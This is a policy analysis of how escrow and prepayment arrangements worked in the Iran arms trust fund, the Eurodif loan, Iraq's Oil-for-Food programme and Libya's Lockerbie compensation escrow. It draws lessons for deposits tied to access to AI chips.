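Iran took longer to recover its money in the trust fund. The fund held about $600 million, probably in large part because of the credit for the destroyers, until the United States returned $200 million of it in 1990. In 2015 Iran pressed the Tribunal to schedule hearings and rule early on the remaining balance and interest. Lisa Grosh, a State Department lawyer who had worked on these cases for nearly 30 years, told Congress that the United States could have lost billions of dollars. She also said that the earlier arms settlements had come at key moments, such as just before a hearing or a decision (*Statement of Lisa Grosh*, 2016). The prospect of a ruling seems to have given the United States a stronger reason to pay than the 1979 memorandum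 did.

On 17 January 2016 the United States and Iran announced that Iran would receive the remaining $400 million and about $1.3 billion in interest. FDD (2016), a Washington research institute critical of the payment, accepted that one could fairly argue that the United States owed the $400 million, which it described as the balance left after other settlements and cancellation charges.

The interest was harder to defend at home, because American taxpayers paid it. The United States had never opened the interest-bearing account it promised in 1979, for reasons that remain unclear. A former Pentagon official testified that the program did not let buyers' accounts earn interest, although other countries were moving spare money into interest-bearing accounts by 1981. With no such account to draw on, the government paid the interest from the Judgment Fund, a standing appropriation for settling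 lawsuits, rather than from the budget of the Pentagon, which had held the money and made the promise.

Brookings' *The United States, Iran, and $1.7 billion* traced the transfers. The Treasury wired the $400 million to the Swiss central bank, and an official from Iran's central bank collected it in Geneva in Swiss franc banknotes. The Judgment Fund could not process a claim of more than ten digits, so the Treasury divided the interest into 13 claims of $99,999,999.99 and one of $10,390,236.28. The Dutch central bank paid out the interest in euro banknotes. Officials said sanctions had made ordinary banks unwilling to handle such payments, but critics pointed out that the United States had wired money to Iran for a smaller settlement in 2015.

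Iran released five Americans that same weekend, and Republicans called the cash a ransom. The administration replied that it had negotiated the two matters separately. But Backemeyer (2016), in *Statement of Christopher Backemeyer*, acknowledged that officials paused the payment when they could not find the imprisoned journalist Jason Rezaian's wife and mother, who were supposed to leave with him. The State Department later said it had held the $400 million until the prisoners were safely out of Iran. Bellinger (2016), in *U.S. Settlement of Iran Claims Tribunal Claim was Prudent*, approved of the settlement but regretted the possible link. Whatever the negotiators intended, the United States could choose when to pay because it held the money, as Algeria's central bank had in 1981.

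The settlement closed only the claims for the trust fund balance and its interest. The Tribunal held hearings in the largest remaining cases in 2019 and was still deliberating in February 2026, according to Smyth.

### What the interest compensated

The 14 claims add up to $1.31 billion. If *r* is the annual rate, compounded over 36 years, then

400 × (1 + *r*)³⁶ = 1,710

and *r* is about 4.1 percent. As simple interest, which does not earn further interest, the rate would be about 9 percent a year. The compound rate drops to roughly 3.7 percent if the payment also covered interest on the $200 million that Iran got back in 1990.

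This was a modest return on money that Iran could not use. American consumer prices roughly tripled over the period, so $1.7 billion in 2016 bought perhaps a third more than $400 million had in 1979. None of it compensated Iran for losing access to American arms. Iran fought Iraq from 1980 to 1988 without the American deliveries it wanted, apart from some covert shipments in 1985 and 1986. A missile might have been worth far more to Iran in those years than its price plus 4 percent interest. But Iran caused part of this loss itself by cancelling billions of dollars of orders before the hostage crisis.

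### Uranium from Eurodif

Most power reactors need enriched uranium, which has a higher concentration of the easily split isotope than natural uranium. Eurodif was a joint venture to enrich uranium in France for several countries. In 1974 the Shah lent France's Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion to build the plant, and the loan entitled Iran to buy 10 percent of the output. Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*. Iran also held 40 percent of Sofidif, a company that owned a quarter of Eurodif, which gave Iran an indirect 10 percent stake in Eurodif.

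Owning part of the plant gave Iran little control over it. Eurodif operated under French law, and only France had access to the enrichment technology. Iran could not have run or moved the plant if France refused to deliver enriched uranium.

The plant opened in 1979, just as Iran's new government lost interest in nuclear power. Iran cancelled its agreement, stopped paying and asked for the loan back with interest. France accepted that it owed the loan, but said that Iran had breached the agreement and owed compensation for refusing its share of the uranium. *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif* records that Eurodif and another company persuaded a Paris court to freeze nine billion francs of the debt. The Los Angeles Times' *France to Repay Some of $1 Billion Loan From Iran* (1986) put the French claim over the uranium at $9 billion, but this was probably the same nine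 billion in francs.

Repayment began in 1986 with an instalment of $330 million. Militants holding French hostages in Lebanon had listed the loan among their demands, though both governments denied a connection. In December 1987, after an apparent agreement on the return of embassy staff, a French spokesman hinted at a second instalment (MEES, *France Hints at Second Repayment of Eurodif Loan*, 1987). As in 2016, a government holding Iran's money paid some of it back while the two sides were also settling what would happen to captives or stranded diplomats.

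Arbitrators ruled on a related dispute over French nuclear reactors that Iran had ordered and then cancelled. In February 1991 they ordered Framatome, the French reactor builder, to pay Iran about $110 million for unfulfilled obligations and interest. That October, MEES's *Iran Ordered to Pay Three French Companies $700mn in Nuclear Dispute* (1991) reported an award of about $716 million against Iran for the cancellation. These rulings did not cover the uranium, but they suggest that both sides had broken promises.

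France and Iran settled the Eurodif dispute at the end of 1991. Iran received a total of $1.6 billion for the loan and interest. If France had paid it all that year, Iran would have earned about 2.8 percent a year since 1974, and earlier instalments would raise this only slightly. American prices had nearly tripled since the loan, so Iran got back much less purchasing power than it had lent, unless France had also paid substantial interest before the dispute.

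By then Iran wanted the uranium after all. France said that the contract had expired in 1990 and refused to deliver. In the Iranian account, this refusal was the real betrayal, because Iran had helped pay for the plant and still owned part of it. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) said that the 1991 agreements gave Iran no right to uranium or technology. If so, Iran had accepted money in place of access, and the refusal did not breach that settlement. Iran still cites the episode as a reason to enrich uranium itself. Eurodif never delivered any enriched uranium to Iran, and in 2007 France was also blocking Iran's dividends under UN sanctions.

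### Paying before delivery

Suppose a recipient state pays $1 billion in advance for chips that the supplier could sell at home for the same price. If the supplier keeps the chips and refunds the money years later with normal interest, it has in effect taken out a loan, and withholding the chips has cost it nothing. If the supplier had also deposited $200 million with a third party, to be forfeited if it didn't deliver, withholding the chips would cost it that deposit. If the buyer instead paid on delivery, the supplier would still face no penalty for withholding, but the buyer would keep its money while it waited.

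Prepayment can work while both sides want to keep trading. The United States sold arms to Iran this way for about 14 years. Suppliers also have a reason to deal fairly, since one that cheats a customer may lose others. But Iran's arrangements failed when political relations collapsed, which was when Iran most needed protection.

The UAE could end up in a similar position if it finances data centres in the United States, as it has promised. The data centres would be under American jurisdiction, and the UAE could not easily withdraw its money if chip deliveries stopped.

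## Oil-for-Food: Iraq's oil revenue under United Nations control

From 1996 to 2003, under the Oil-for-Food Programme, companies that bought Iraqi oil paid the full price into an escrow account in New York, and Iraq could not legally touch the money. The United Nations used it to pay for food and medicine for Iraqis, compensation for the victims of Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait, and its own costs. The account took in about $64 billion, eight times as much as the Bank of England held for the hostage deal. Iraq could not forfeit the money by breaking a promise, so the account was not a bond. But it collected money from an unwilling government year after year, which the Security Account in the Netherlands failed to do.

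### Why Iraq held out until 1996

Four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the UN Security Council banned almost all trade with Iraq. A military coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in early 1991, but the Council kept the ban in place. Other countries would be allowed to buy Iraqi oil again once the Council agreed that Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and certain missiles.

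Two resolutions later that year, 706 and 712, offered Iraq a way to sell some oil before then. It could export up to $1.6 billion worth over six months if the buyers paid into a UN escrow account. Iraq rejected the terms, under which the UN would also take 30 percent of the money for compensation and supervise the distribution of the food and medicine that Iraq bought.

*The Management of the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme* (Volcker, Goldstone and Pieth, 2005) explains why. The three led an independent inquiry set up by UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan and chaired by Paul Volcker, a former head of the US Federal Reserve. They found that Iraq wanted the ban lifted entirely and feared that a relief programme would reduce the pressure on the Council to lift it. Iraq also objected to the terms, which required it to export only through a pipeline across Turkey, accept UN inspectors in the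 offices of its State Oil Marketing Organization (SOMO), and let the UN distribute goods in the Kurdish north.

In July 1993 the two sides had a draft agreement, but the Iraqi delegation suddenly went home. Rolf Ekeus, the head of the UN weapons inspectors, was visiting Baghdad at the time, and Iraq's leaders got the impression that the Council might soon lift the ban. Boutros Boutros-Ghali, then secretary-general, tried to correct them. Iraq's foreign minister told him that the country would "wait and suffer".

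If Iraq had accepted the 1991 offer and the Council had kept renewing it, Iraq could have sold roughly $16 billion of oil before its first tanker loaded under the later scheme in December 1996. Iraq could hold out partly because it was still selling some oil to its neighbours in breach of the ban.

By early 1995 France and Russia were arguing for easier terms, and the United States was losing support for the sanctions. It responded with a new offer that it hoped Iraq would have no reason to reject. Resolution 986, adopted that April, let Iraq sell $1 billion of oil every 90 days and use a second export terminal. Iraq rejected this too. That summer Hussein Kamel, the general who had overseen Iraq's weapons programmes, defected. Iraq considered the offer seriously only after the revelations that followed had ended any chance of sanctions being lifted early. According to the Washington Institute,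 a research group, Iraq said on 16 January 1996 that it was ready to talk. It signed a memorandum with the UN on 20 May.

The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* instead attributes the government's acceptance to fear of unrest as living standards fell. The hardship was severe. The UN estimated that the average Iraqi ate about 1,275 calories a day, against a requirement of 2,100. But living standards had been falling for years, so the defection better explains why Iraq accepted escrow when it did, after it had stopped expecting anything better.

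### One barrel's revenue

SOMO chose its own customers and negotiated the contracts. The Council's sanctions committee, made up of all 15 Council members, handled the next steps under a procedure its chairman set out in *Letter dated 8 August 1996 from the Chairman of the Security Council* (Eitel, 1996). SOMO proposed a pricing formula, and independent oil experts at UN headquarters, called overseers, advised the committee on whether the formula reflected the market. It took effect if no committee member objected within two business days. Two overseers then checked each contract, normally within 24 hours. Overseers could not review contracts with buyers of their own nationality.

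After approval, the buyer's bank opened a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay once it receives certain documents, such as proof that the cargo has been loaded. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the Secretariat of the United Nations* (United Nations and Government of Iraq, 1996) required each letter to contain an irrevocable promise to pay the "Iraq Account", which was held at the New York branch of the French bank Banque Nationale de Paris (BNP). BNP added its own guarantee to the letter and sent Iraq's central bank a copy for information. The overseers then notified UN inspectors at the export terminal, who allowed the tanker to load but could stop the loading if they saw anything irregular. The UN Secretariat corresponded to the escrow agent in the Algiers escrow, and BNP to the depositary.

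The UN divided the money by fixed shares. The table shows where $100 million went under the original percentages and after the Council changed them in December 2000.

| Use | Original split | From December 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Goods for central and southern Iraq | $53 million | $59 million |
| Goods for the Kurdish north | $13 million | $13 million |
| UN Compensation Fund | $30 million | $25 million |
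| UN administration | $2.2 million | $2.2 million |
| Weapons inspections | $0.8 million | $0.8 million |
| Repaying states that had funded an earlier UN account | $1 million | None |

Oil sold for an average of $17.92 a barrel in the first six months. About $9.50 of that went to goods for central and southern Iraq, $2.33 to goods for the north and $5.38 to compensation. The remaining 72 cents or so covered the three smaller items.

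Paying for the goods took a second set of approvals. An Iraqi ministry signed a contract with a supplier, and the supplier's government sent the contract to the UN. If the committee approved it, BNP opened a letter of credit in the supplier's favour. The bank paid only after inspectors at the Iraqi border confirmed that the goods had arrived. In the north, UN agencies did much of the buying and all of the distribution.

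This was payment on delivery, which does not penalize a late supplier. Buyers of equipment often require a performance bond, a sum that the supplier loses if it fails to deliver. Such a bond is the closest thing in ordinary trade to an access deposit, but the committee banned it. Eitel's procedures stated that "performance bonds may not be opened", and a supplier that owed Iraq compensation had to pay it into the Iraq Account. The committee presumably wanted to prevent Iraq from receiving money that the UN did not control, and this worry proved justified.

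### What gave the account its force

The Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it make decisions that bind every member state. It had already used this power to ban trade in Iraqi oil, and Resolution 986 exempted only sales that went through the account. A refinery in Italy or Texas that paid Baghdad directly therefore broke its own country's law, at least where the government enforced the sanctions. Iraq could refuse to sell, but it could not lawfully sell on other terms. The Council imposed these terms on Iraq, whereas a supplier state would have to agree to an access deposit.

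The Council also protected the money from Iraq's creditors. The UN Security Council's *Iraq, U.N. Doc. S/RES/986 (1995)* (1995) made the oil immune from seizure while Iraq owned it and gave the account the UN's own privileges and immunities. Otherwise, a bank that Iraq had failed to repay could have asked a court to seize a cargo or freeze the account. The immunity applied in every UN member state, far more widely than the Security Account's immunity did.

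Physical control of the oil also mattered. Under the programme, Iraq could export oil by only two routes, the pipeline to the Turkish port of Ceyhan and the Mina al-Bakr terminal in the Persian Gulf, and the larger share had to go through Turkey. Inspectors could watch both terminals, but they did not try to watch every truck that crossed Iraq's borders, which would have been impossible.

Finally, the buyers paid directly into the UN account. Iraq could not stop paying, as Iran had in 1992, because it never held the money. The UN took out the compensation share before any Iraqi ministry ordered food.

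Iraq still controlled the wells. When it proposed below-market prices for December 2000, the overseers and the committee rejected them, and exports stopped for the first twelve days of the month. Many buyers then stayed away because Iraq was demanding illegal payments. The UN estimated that the programme had lost about 2 billion euros by March 2001. An account that takes a share of a government's income depends on the government continuing to earn it, and Iraq's leaders could bear a loss of revenue more easily than the people whose food that revenue bought.

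### Surcharges and underpriced oil

Iraq could choose its trading partners, and Volcker and colleagues found that it first used this freedom to win political support. It favoured companies from countries that wanted to end the sanctions, and Russian companies bought $19.3 billion of oil, almost a third of the total. Iraq also gave individuals it considered useful the right to buy oil. They could pass this right on to a trading company, presumably for a commission.

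In 2000 Iraq complained that the account did not cover the cost of producing the oil and asked the UN to let buyers pay 1.5 euros a barrel into a separate Iraqi account. The committee took no action because the payments would have broken the sanctions. By the end of November Iraq was demanding a secret surcharge of 50 cents a barrel, which it cut to between 25 and 30 cents the following January.

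The surcharge worked only if the official price was below the oil's market value. Suppose a barrel was worth $20 and the UN had approved a price of $19.60. The buyer could pay $19.60 into the escrow account and 30 cents to Iraq, and still be 10 cents better off than if it had bought the oil elsewhere. BNP would receive what the contract specified, so its records would not show that the oil had been underpriced by 40 cents.

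Some established buyers refused to take part, and shell companies took their place. In the first half of 2001, companies registered in Liechtenstein bought more Iraqi oil than Russian companies did. Most of the surcharges went to bank accounts in Jordan and Lebanon, often in the names of Iraqi officials. Buyers delivered almost a third in cash to Iraqi embassies, including more than $52 million in Moscow, and diplomats flew some of the Moscow cash to Baghdad in diplomatic pouches. The inquiry put total surcharges at $228.8 million.

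The United States and Britain largely solved the problem in late 2001 by withholding their approval of the committee's price until the end of each month, then accepting only a price that matched that month's market prices. This left buyers little margin from which to pay Iraq. Exports fell as buyers lost interest, and Iraq dropped the surcharge in September 2002.

### Kickbacks on supply contracts

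The kickbacks on imports involved more money, and that money came out of the escrow account. In August 2000 Iraq's vice president, on Saddam Hussein's orders, told every ministry to collect a payment from its suppliers. The payment soon became 10 percent or more. For a shipment of trucks worth $10 million, the ministry and the supplier would sign a contract for $11 million. After an inspector confirmed that the trucks had arrived, BNP paid the supplier $11 million, and the supplier sent $1 million back to Iraq through a bank in Jordan or Lebanon. The contract might describe the extra million as an after-sales service fee or, despite the committee's ban, as a performance bond.

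Iraq also charged suppliers for transporting goods inside the country, an expense it should have covered. Volcker and colleagues estimated that the 10 percent fees brought in $1.06 billion and the transport charges $530 million. The total of about $1.6 billion was less than 5 percent of what the programme spent on goods for central and southern Iraq, but seven times what Iraq made from the surcharges.

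The inspectors checked that the goods had arrived, and most had, but they did not certify that the prices were fair. Cotecna, the Swiss company that did these inspections from 1999, said the UN had turned down its offer to check prices, according to the Congressional Research Service. An access deposit would have a similar weakness. A certifier could confirm that chips had arrived on time without noticing that the supplier state had raised their price, or demanded more investment for the next licence, to recover the money it had forfeited over the previous shipment.

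### Smuggling outside the account

Most of Iraq's illicit income came from oil exported outside the programme. Trucks carried it to Turkey and Jordan, ships took it through the Gulf, and from late 2000 a pipeline delivered up to 200,000 barrels a day to Syria. Jordan received its oil at a heavy discount in exchange for goods. A naval force patrolled the Gulf but intercepted only about a quarter of the oil smuggled by that route.

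GAO's *Lessons Learned from Oil for Food Program Indicate the Need to Strengthen* (2006) compares three estimates for the years of the programme. One came from the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion.

| Illicit income | Volcker and colleagues | GAO | Iraq Survey Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil surcharges | $0.23 billion | $0.9 billion | $0.23 billion |
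| Kickbacks on imports | $1.6 billion | $3.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Smuggling and other outside trade | $8.4 billion | $5.7 billion | $6.8 billion |
| Total | $10.2 billion | $10.1 billion | $8.5 billion |

The first two totals nearly match, but only because their differences cancel out. GAO had no Iraqi records. It assumed kickbacks and a surcharge of 25 cents on every barrel from 1997, three years before the surcharge demands began. The inquiry used Iraqi ministry and bank records, so its figures for surcharges and kickbacks are more reliable. Smuggling is harder to measure. GAO subtracted legal exports and domestic consumption from Iraq's estimated production and assumed that smugglers sold the rest for one-third to two-thirds less than the official price. The inquiry did a similar calculation from SOMO's data but applied no such discount, which probably explains part of the gap between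 the two smuggling estimates.

By all of these estimates, smuggling accounted for more than half of the illicit income. By the inquiry's figures, the surcharges and kickbacks together came to less than 3 percent of the programme's oil revenue. The Washington Institute had warned that Saddam could easily divert at least 10 percent. Iraq therefore diverted less money from the account than some critics had feared, but a large smuggling trade bypassed it.

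Council members knew about much of this trade and made a political choice to tolerate it, which no bank or inspector could have corrected. Jordan was an American ally that depended on Iraqi oil, and successive American administrations sent Congress annual waivers that spared Jordan and Turkey from US penalties for breaking the sanctions. The Council also relied on Iraq's neighbours to keep weapons out of Iraq, which gave it a reason not to punish them over oil.

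### The bank and the UN's managers

None of these schemes required BNP to pay out money against its instructions, but the inquiry criticized the choice of the bank and its conduct. Its first interim report, in February 2005, found that the UN had not followed its own rules on competitive bidding when it chose BNP. In October 2005 it reported that BNP also served companies involved in buying the oil, and had not told the UN everything it knew about who was really financing the purchases. A depositary that also works for the other parties to a deal may learn of a fraud and have a reason to keep quiet. UN auditors also worried that too much money was held in one bank, and after 2000 the UN spread new deposits among several others.

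The UN's management was a more serious problem. Volcker's inquiry found that the Council had never clearly defined who was responsible for what, and that neither the Council nor the Secretariat controlled the whole programme. GAO counted more than a dozen organizations involved in running it. Suppliers told the Secretariat's Office of the Iraq Programme that Iraq was demanding kickbacks, but the office did not pass this on to the sanctions committee. In 2000 it also turned down a proposal from the UN's internal auditors to assess the risks in the division that managed the programme. Only two to six auditors worked on Oil-for-Food at any time, and they never reviewed the contracts for central and southern Iraq, where most of the money went.

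Some of the supervisors had interests of their own. Volcker and colleagues named Benon Sevan, who ran the office, as the most prominent person to whom Iraq allocated oil. Sevan denied wrongdoing. Cotecna won its contract while it had ties to Kofi Annan's son, which created at least the appearance of a conflict of interest.

The US State Department thought that GAO put too much weight on internal controls. It argued that decisions by the Council's member states had let Iraq manipulate the programme, and that better controls would have achieved little without political will. GAO disagreed, but the record partly supports the State Department. About 60 American officials checked supply contracts for goods with military uses, and GAO credited the committee with limiting Iraq's military purchases, but nobody put the same effort into checking prices. The surcharges ended when two governments decided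 to use a veto they had always had.

The programme also did much of what the Council wanted. GAO concluded that it had averted a humanitarian crisis by raising food intake and reducing malnutrition. Its failures mainly show that there are limits to what an escrow agent can check, and that the states backing it may not want it to check.

### The Compensation Fund

The compensation payments continued for almost two decades after the rest of the programme ended. In 1991 the Council had declared Iraq liable for the direct losses caused by the invasion and created the UN Compensation Commission to decide claims. The Commission received about 2.7 million claims for a total of $352 billion, and awarded $52.4 billion to some 1.5 million claimants. Its Governing Council, which had the same member states as the Security Council, approved every award, and Iraq could comment but not appeal. Each successful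 individual claimant in the most urgent categories received up to $2,500 before companies and governments were paid anything.

The money came from the UN Compensation Fund, which took a percentage of Iraq's oil export revenue. The UN Compensation Commission's *The Compensation Fund* lists the changes to that percentage. The share was 30 percent until December 2000, when the Security Council cut it to 25 percent to leave more for Iraqi civilians. In May 2003, after the American-led invasion overthrew Saddam Hussein, Resolution 1483 lifted the trade sanctions and reduced the share to 5 percent.

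The payments continued under Iraq's new leaders, even though they had not invaded Kuwait and the country needed money for reconstruction. By January 2006 the Commission had paid only about $20.3 billion. More than 60 percent of the eventual total came later, from a much smaller share of Iraq's oil revenue.

Resolution 1483 bound any internationally recognized Iraqi government to keep paying unless that government and the Commission's Governing Council agreed otherwise. Gaffey (2022), in *Letter dated 10 February 2022 from the President of the Governing Council*, reported that Iraq used this exception while fighting Islamic State. In December 2014, with Kuwait's support, the Governing Council let Iraq stop paying for a year, and later extended the pause twice. Payments resumed in 2018 at 0.5 percent of oil revenue, rising to 1.5 percent in 2019 and 3 percent from 2020. Iraq made the last payment,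 of about $629 million, on 13 January 2022, which completed the $52.4 billion.

Iraq probably had reasons beyond legal obligation to keep paying. For several years after 2003, the Council also shielded Iraq's oil revenue from creditors, to whom the country still owed an estimated $51 billion in 2005. Iraq might have lost that protection if it had defied the Council over compensation. Paying in full was also how Iraq could settle one of the last obligations left from its invasion of Kuwait and repair relations between the two countries.

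The terms made it easier for Iraq to comply. Iraq owed a percentage of its oil revenue, so its payments fell when oil prices fell, whereas Iran had to keep a fixed minimum in its Security Account. The Commission also charged no interest, so Iraq paid nothing extra for the three-year pause. Kuwait, which had agreed to the pause, bore the cost of waiting.

The Compensation Fund diverted money owed to Iraq, as the United States had proposed doing with money owed to Iran. It could divert large sums because foreign companies regularly owed Iraq money for oil. An AI access deal could similarly have customers in the recipient state pay part of the price of each chip shipment into escrow, and the seller would lose that money if the next shipment came late. But the loss would usually fall on a company such as Nvidia. It would matter to the supplier government only as far as the government cared about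 the company's revenue or took a share of the sales.

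## Libya's Lockerbie escrow: payment tied to the lifting of sanctions

Libya, like Iraq, paid compensation for an attack while under sanctions, but it negotiated the terms itself and tied each payment to the lifting of penalties against it. In August 2003 it put $2.7 billion into a Swiss escrow account for the families of the 270 people killed in the Lockerbie bombing, or $10 million per victim. The families would receive the money in three tranches as the United Nations and the United States lifted their penalties. If those decisions came too late, much of the money would go back to Libya. The contract was between Libya and private claimants, but governments that had not signed it decided whether its conditions were met.

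### Why Libya negotiated with the families

On 21 December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie, killing all 259 people on board and 11 on the ground. The United States and Scotland charged two Libyan agents in 1991, and the next year the UN Security Council imposed sanctions to make Libya hand them over. When Libya did so in 1999, the Council suspended its sanctions without formally ending them, and separate American sanctions stayed in force. In 2001 a Scottish court sitting in the Netherlands convicted one of the two men.

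At first, the families could not sue Libya in the United States because foreign governments are generally immune there. In 1996 Congress allowed some lawsuits against governments on the State Department's list of state sponsors of terrorism, which included Libya. Settlement talks began in 2001, according to *The Bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 Over Lockerbie* by Pounian, one of the families' lawyers.

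The families probably could not have collected a court award, because the president could block it on national-security grounds. Anthony Sebok, a law professor, therefore suggested in a 2002 FindLaw column that Libya's offer was really aimed at the State Department. On this reading, Libya offered the families money partly so that they too would want the sanctions lifted.

### Three tranches and a deadline

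In October 2002, Libya offered to pay $4 million per victim when the UN lifted its sanctions, another $4 million when the United States lifted specified sanctions, and $2 million when the United States took Libya off the terrorism list. The escrow would last eight months unless the parties extended it. The table shows what would happen to the $10 million for each victim when the escrow ended.

| Conditions met by the deadline | Paid to the family | Returned to Libya |
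|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing, and the settlement would be void | $10 million |
| End of UN sanctions only | $5 million | $5 million |
| End of UN and US sanctions | $8 million | $2 million |
| All three | $10 million | Nothing |

The second row includes an extra $1 million, because the families had agreed to drop their lawsuits only if they got at least $5 million per victim. Their lawyers warned that the three events could depend on matters "completely out of our control", according to a letter quoted in Fox News' *Libya Sets Conditions for Paying Pan Am 103 Victims*.

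Libya originally wanted every family to accept the deal, which would have let a single refusal block it. It dropped this demand in May 2003, and representatives of 269 of the 270 victims accepted.

OODA Loop (2003), citing Reuters, reported that the two sides considered the Bank of England as the escrow holder. They chose the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel instead, a bank that central banks own and use. They signed the escrow agreement in London on 13 August 2003 after an 11-hour session, according to CBS News' *Libya OKs $2.7B Lockerbie Fund*. Libya began transferring the money a week later.

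Each condition for payment was a public act by the Security Council or the American government, so the parties could hardly disagree about whether it had occurred, and the BIS did not have to decide whether Libya had given up terrorism. Specifying which American sanctions had to be lifted also avoided an argument, since some restrictions would remain for as long as Libya was on the terrorism list.

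### France and the first payment

On 15 August Libya wrote to the Security Council accepting responsibility for the actions of its officials. The United States announced that it would not oppose ending the UN sanctions, partly "to allow the families' settlement to go forward", according to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2003).

France could still veto the resolution. In 1999 Libya had paid $33 million for the 1989 bombing of a French airliner over Niger, or about $194,000 per victim. *Libya, Lockerbie, and the Long-Delayed Settlement Relating to Pan Am Flight 103* (Sebok, 2003) describes how France threatened a veto unless the victims' families got more. The Council postponed its vote for a few days, then lifted the sanctions on 12 September by 13 votes to none, with France and the United States abstaining. The French settlement rose to about $1 million per victim,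 according to *Libya* (Mark, 2005), a briefing for Congress. France had no part in the Lockerbie contract, but Libya had to pay for the French cooperation it needed to meet the first condition.

The Lockerbie families then received their first $4 million each, a total of $1.076 billion.

### The deadline for American sanctions

The eight months ended on 22 April 2004, although Libya's prime minister at one point gave the date as 12 May. He and the foreign minister used the deadline to press the United States. In December 2003 Libya had also agreed to give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. The United States relaxed its travel ban and let companies negotiate their return to Libya, but the main sanctions were still in place as the deadline approached.

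Libya gave the United States three more months. One of the families' lawyers said in China Daily's *Libya extends deadline on ending US sanctions* (2004) that Libyan officials were frustrated but understood that it would be "catastrophic to blow up the process now". On 23 April, the day after the original deadline, the United States allowed most trade with Libya and investment there. But it kept Libyan assets frozen and direct flights banned, so the second condition was still unmet. In July Libya extended the deadline again, to 22 September.

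Five days before that date, *US puts Lockerbie payouts in jeopardy* (Buncombe, 2004) reported that more than $1.5 billion was about to return to Libya. That figure seems to leave out the extra $1 million that each family would still have received. Counting that payment, the families stood to lose about $1.35 billion.

On 20 September President George W. Bush signed an order ending the national emergency declared in 1986 and the remaining economic sanctions under it. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2004) credited Libya's disarmament and added that the Lockerbie families should receive over $1 billion "as a result". The order also released at least $1 billion in frozen Libyan assets, and each family received its second $4 million payment.

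This last step came two days before the escrow was due to expire, and the deadline probably affected its timing. But Bush had already eased most of the trade restrictions in April and wanted to reward Libya for disarming, so the timing is weak evidence that the families' money could have persuaded him to lift sanctions he wanted to keep.

### Libya takes back the last tranche

Getting Libya off the terrorism list was harder. Libya was accused of plotting to assassinate Crown Prince Abdullah of Saudi Arabia, and the White House said Libya had to address these concerns. Before the secretary of state could remove Libya, the president also had to give Congress at least 45 days' notice and certify that Libya had not recently supported terrorism.

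Libya extended the escrow seven times, according to Pounian, and most of the extensions were probably short ones after September 2004. It then refused another extension and moved the remaining money, about $540 million, into its own account at the BIS. Libya's central bank announced the withdrawal without giving a reason, according to Fox News' *Libya Withdraws Lockerbie Victims' Money*. The television programme Good Morning America dated the withdrawal to February 2005, while Libya's lawyers later said the escrow agreement had expired in December 2004.

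A lawyer for some of the families acknowledged that the contract allowed this. In The Herald's *Diplomatic row threatens payout in Lockerbie compensation deal*, Jim Swire, a spokesman for the British families, said that Libya seemed to have kept its side of the agreement and that the United States should explain why Libya was still on the list.

In May 2006 the United States announced that it would remove Libya from its list of state sponsors of terrorism, and it did so on 30 June, about 16 months after Libya withdrew the remaining escrow money. Libya had then received everything it had asked for and had paid 80 percent of the agreed amount. Its lawyers said that it no longer had to pay the last $2 million per victim, according to The Irish Times' *Libya urged to pay Lockerbie families*.

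Some families blamed the State Department. According to VOA, the US government's broadcaster, the department's spokesman called compensation a matter between Libya and the families' lawyers, but said the department was urging Libya to revive the escrow. His description of compensation was legally sound because the United States had promised the families nothing, even though the last payment had depended entirely on a US decision.

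### The 2008 agreement

The families had lost their legal claim to the last tranche, but they still had support in Congress. *Libya* (Blanchard 2008) describes how members of Congress held up the nomination of an ambassador and money for a new embassy. They also barred direct American aid until the State Department certified, among other things, that Libya had made the final Lockerbie payments. Early in 2008 Congress made it easier for victims of terrorism to seize Libyan property to satisfy court awards. This gave Libya a reason to pay, since a settlement could protect its assets.

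The two governments signed a wider agreement in Tripoli on 14 August 2008. It covered Libyan claims over American military action as well as American claims over terrorism. The text, published as the US State Department's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Libya* (2008), set out another escrow-like exchange:

1. A humanitarian fund would collect $1.8 billion. The agreement did not say who had to contribute.
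2. Once the fund had the full amount, $1.5 billion would go to an account for American claimants and $300 million to one for Libyan claimants.
3. Each government would restore the other's normal legal immunity and end the lawsuits that the agreement covered. Neither could pay out money from its account until it had restored the immunity.

This time the American government was a party, and it could not pay its citizens until it had met its obligations. Libya also had less reason to fear that the United States would take the money and leave Libyan property exposed. The fund would expire after six months, but money left in it would not automatically return to Libya. The governments would have to agree on where to send it.

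Libya made the last two deposits for the American account, $600 million each, on 30 and 31 October, according to CBS News. On 31 October the secretary of state certified that the United States had received the full $1.5 billion, and Bush issued an order declaring the claims settled. The Sun Journal reported that in November the Treasury transferred $504 million of the $536 million owed to the Lockerbie families into an account run by their lawyers, with the rest to follow.

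The $536 million is exactly $2 million for each of 268 families, the number most reports gave by then. It included nothing extra for the more than two years the families had waited since Libya left the terrorism list.

The agreement also ended claims by people who had not negotiated it. One American family had already won a judgment against Libya over the bombing of the French airliner. According to the Congressional Research Service (2018), the family argued that the U.S. government had taken its property by ending its claim and owed it compensation, but it lost the case.

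### Who paid for the delay

In one respect, the 2003 escrow is closer to an access deposit than the other arrangements between Libya, the families and the governments. Libya could take its money back if a date was missed, and nobody had to prove that the delay was unreasonable. This was true even if the United States had good security reasons to keep Libya on the list of state sponsors of terrorism.

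The United States lost none of its own money by delaying. The delay cost the families about $540 million, at least until 2008, and Libya got that money back. The families could only lobby their government and hope that it cared about their loss. Lobbying may have helped in September 2004, when the administration was ready to act anyway, but it did not get Libya off the terrorism list in time.

The deadline also gave Libya mixed incentives. It wanted to leave the list soon, which is presumably why it granted so many extensions. But once it expected to leave eventually, it could save $2 million per victim by letting the escrow lapse first. The contract could have removed this incentive by keeping the money at the BIS until the United States decided, or by extending the deadline automatically once the president had notified Congress. Libya could fairly have objected to the first option, because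 its money might have been locked up indefinitely.

Because the money was divided into tranches, the families kept the $8 million they had already received when the last condition was not met. A single payment for all three conditions would have left them with nothing in 2005. Negotiators later used staged payments to release Iran's frozen funds.

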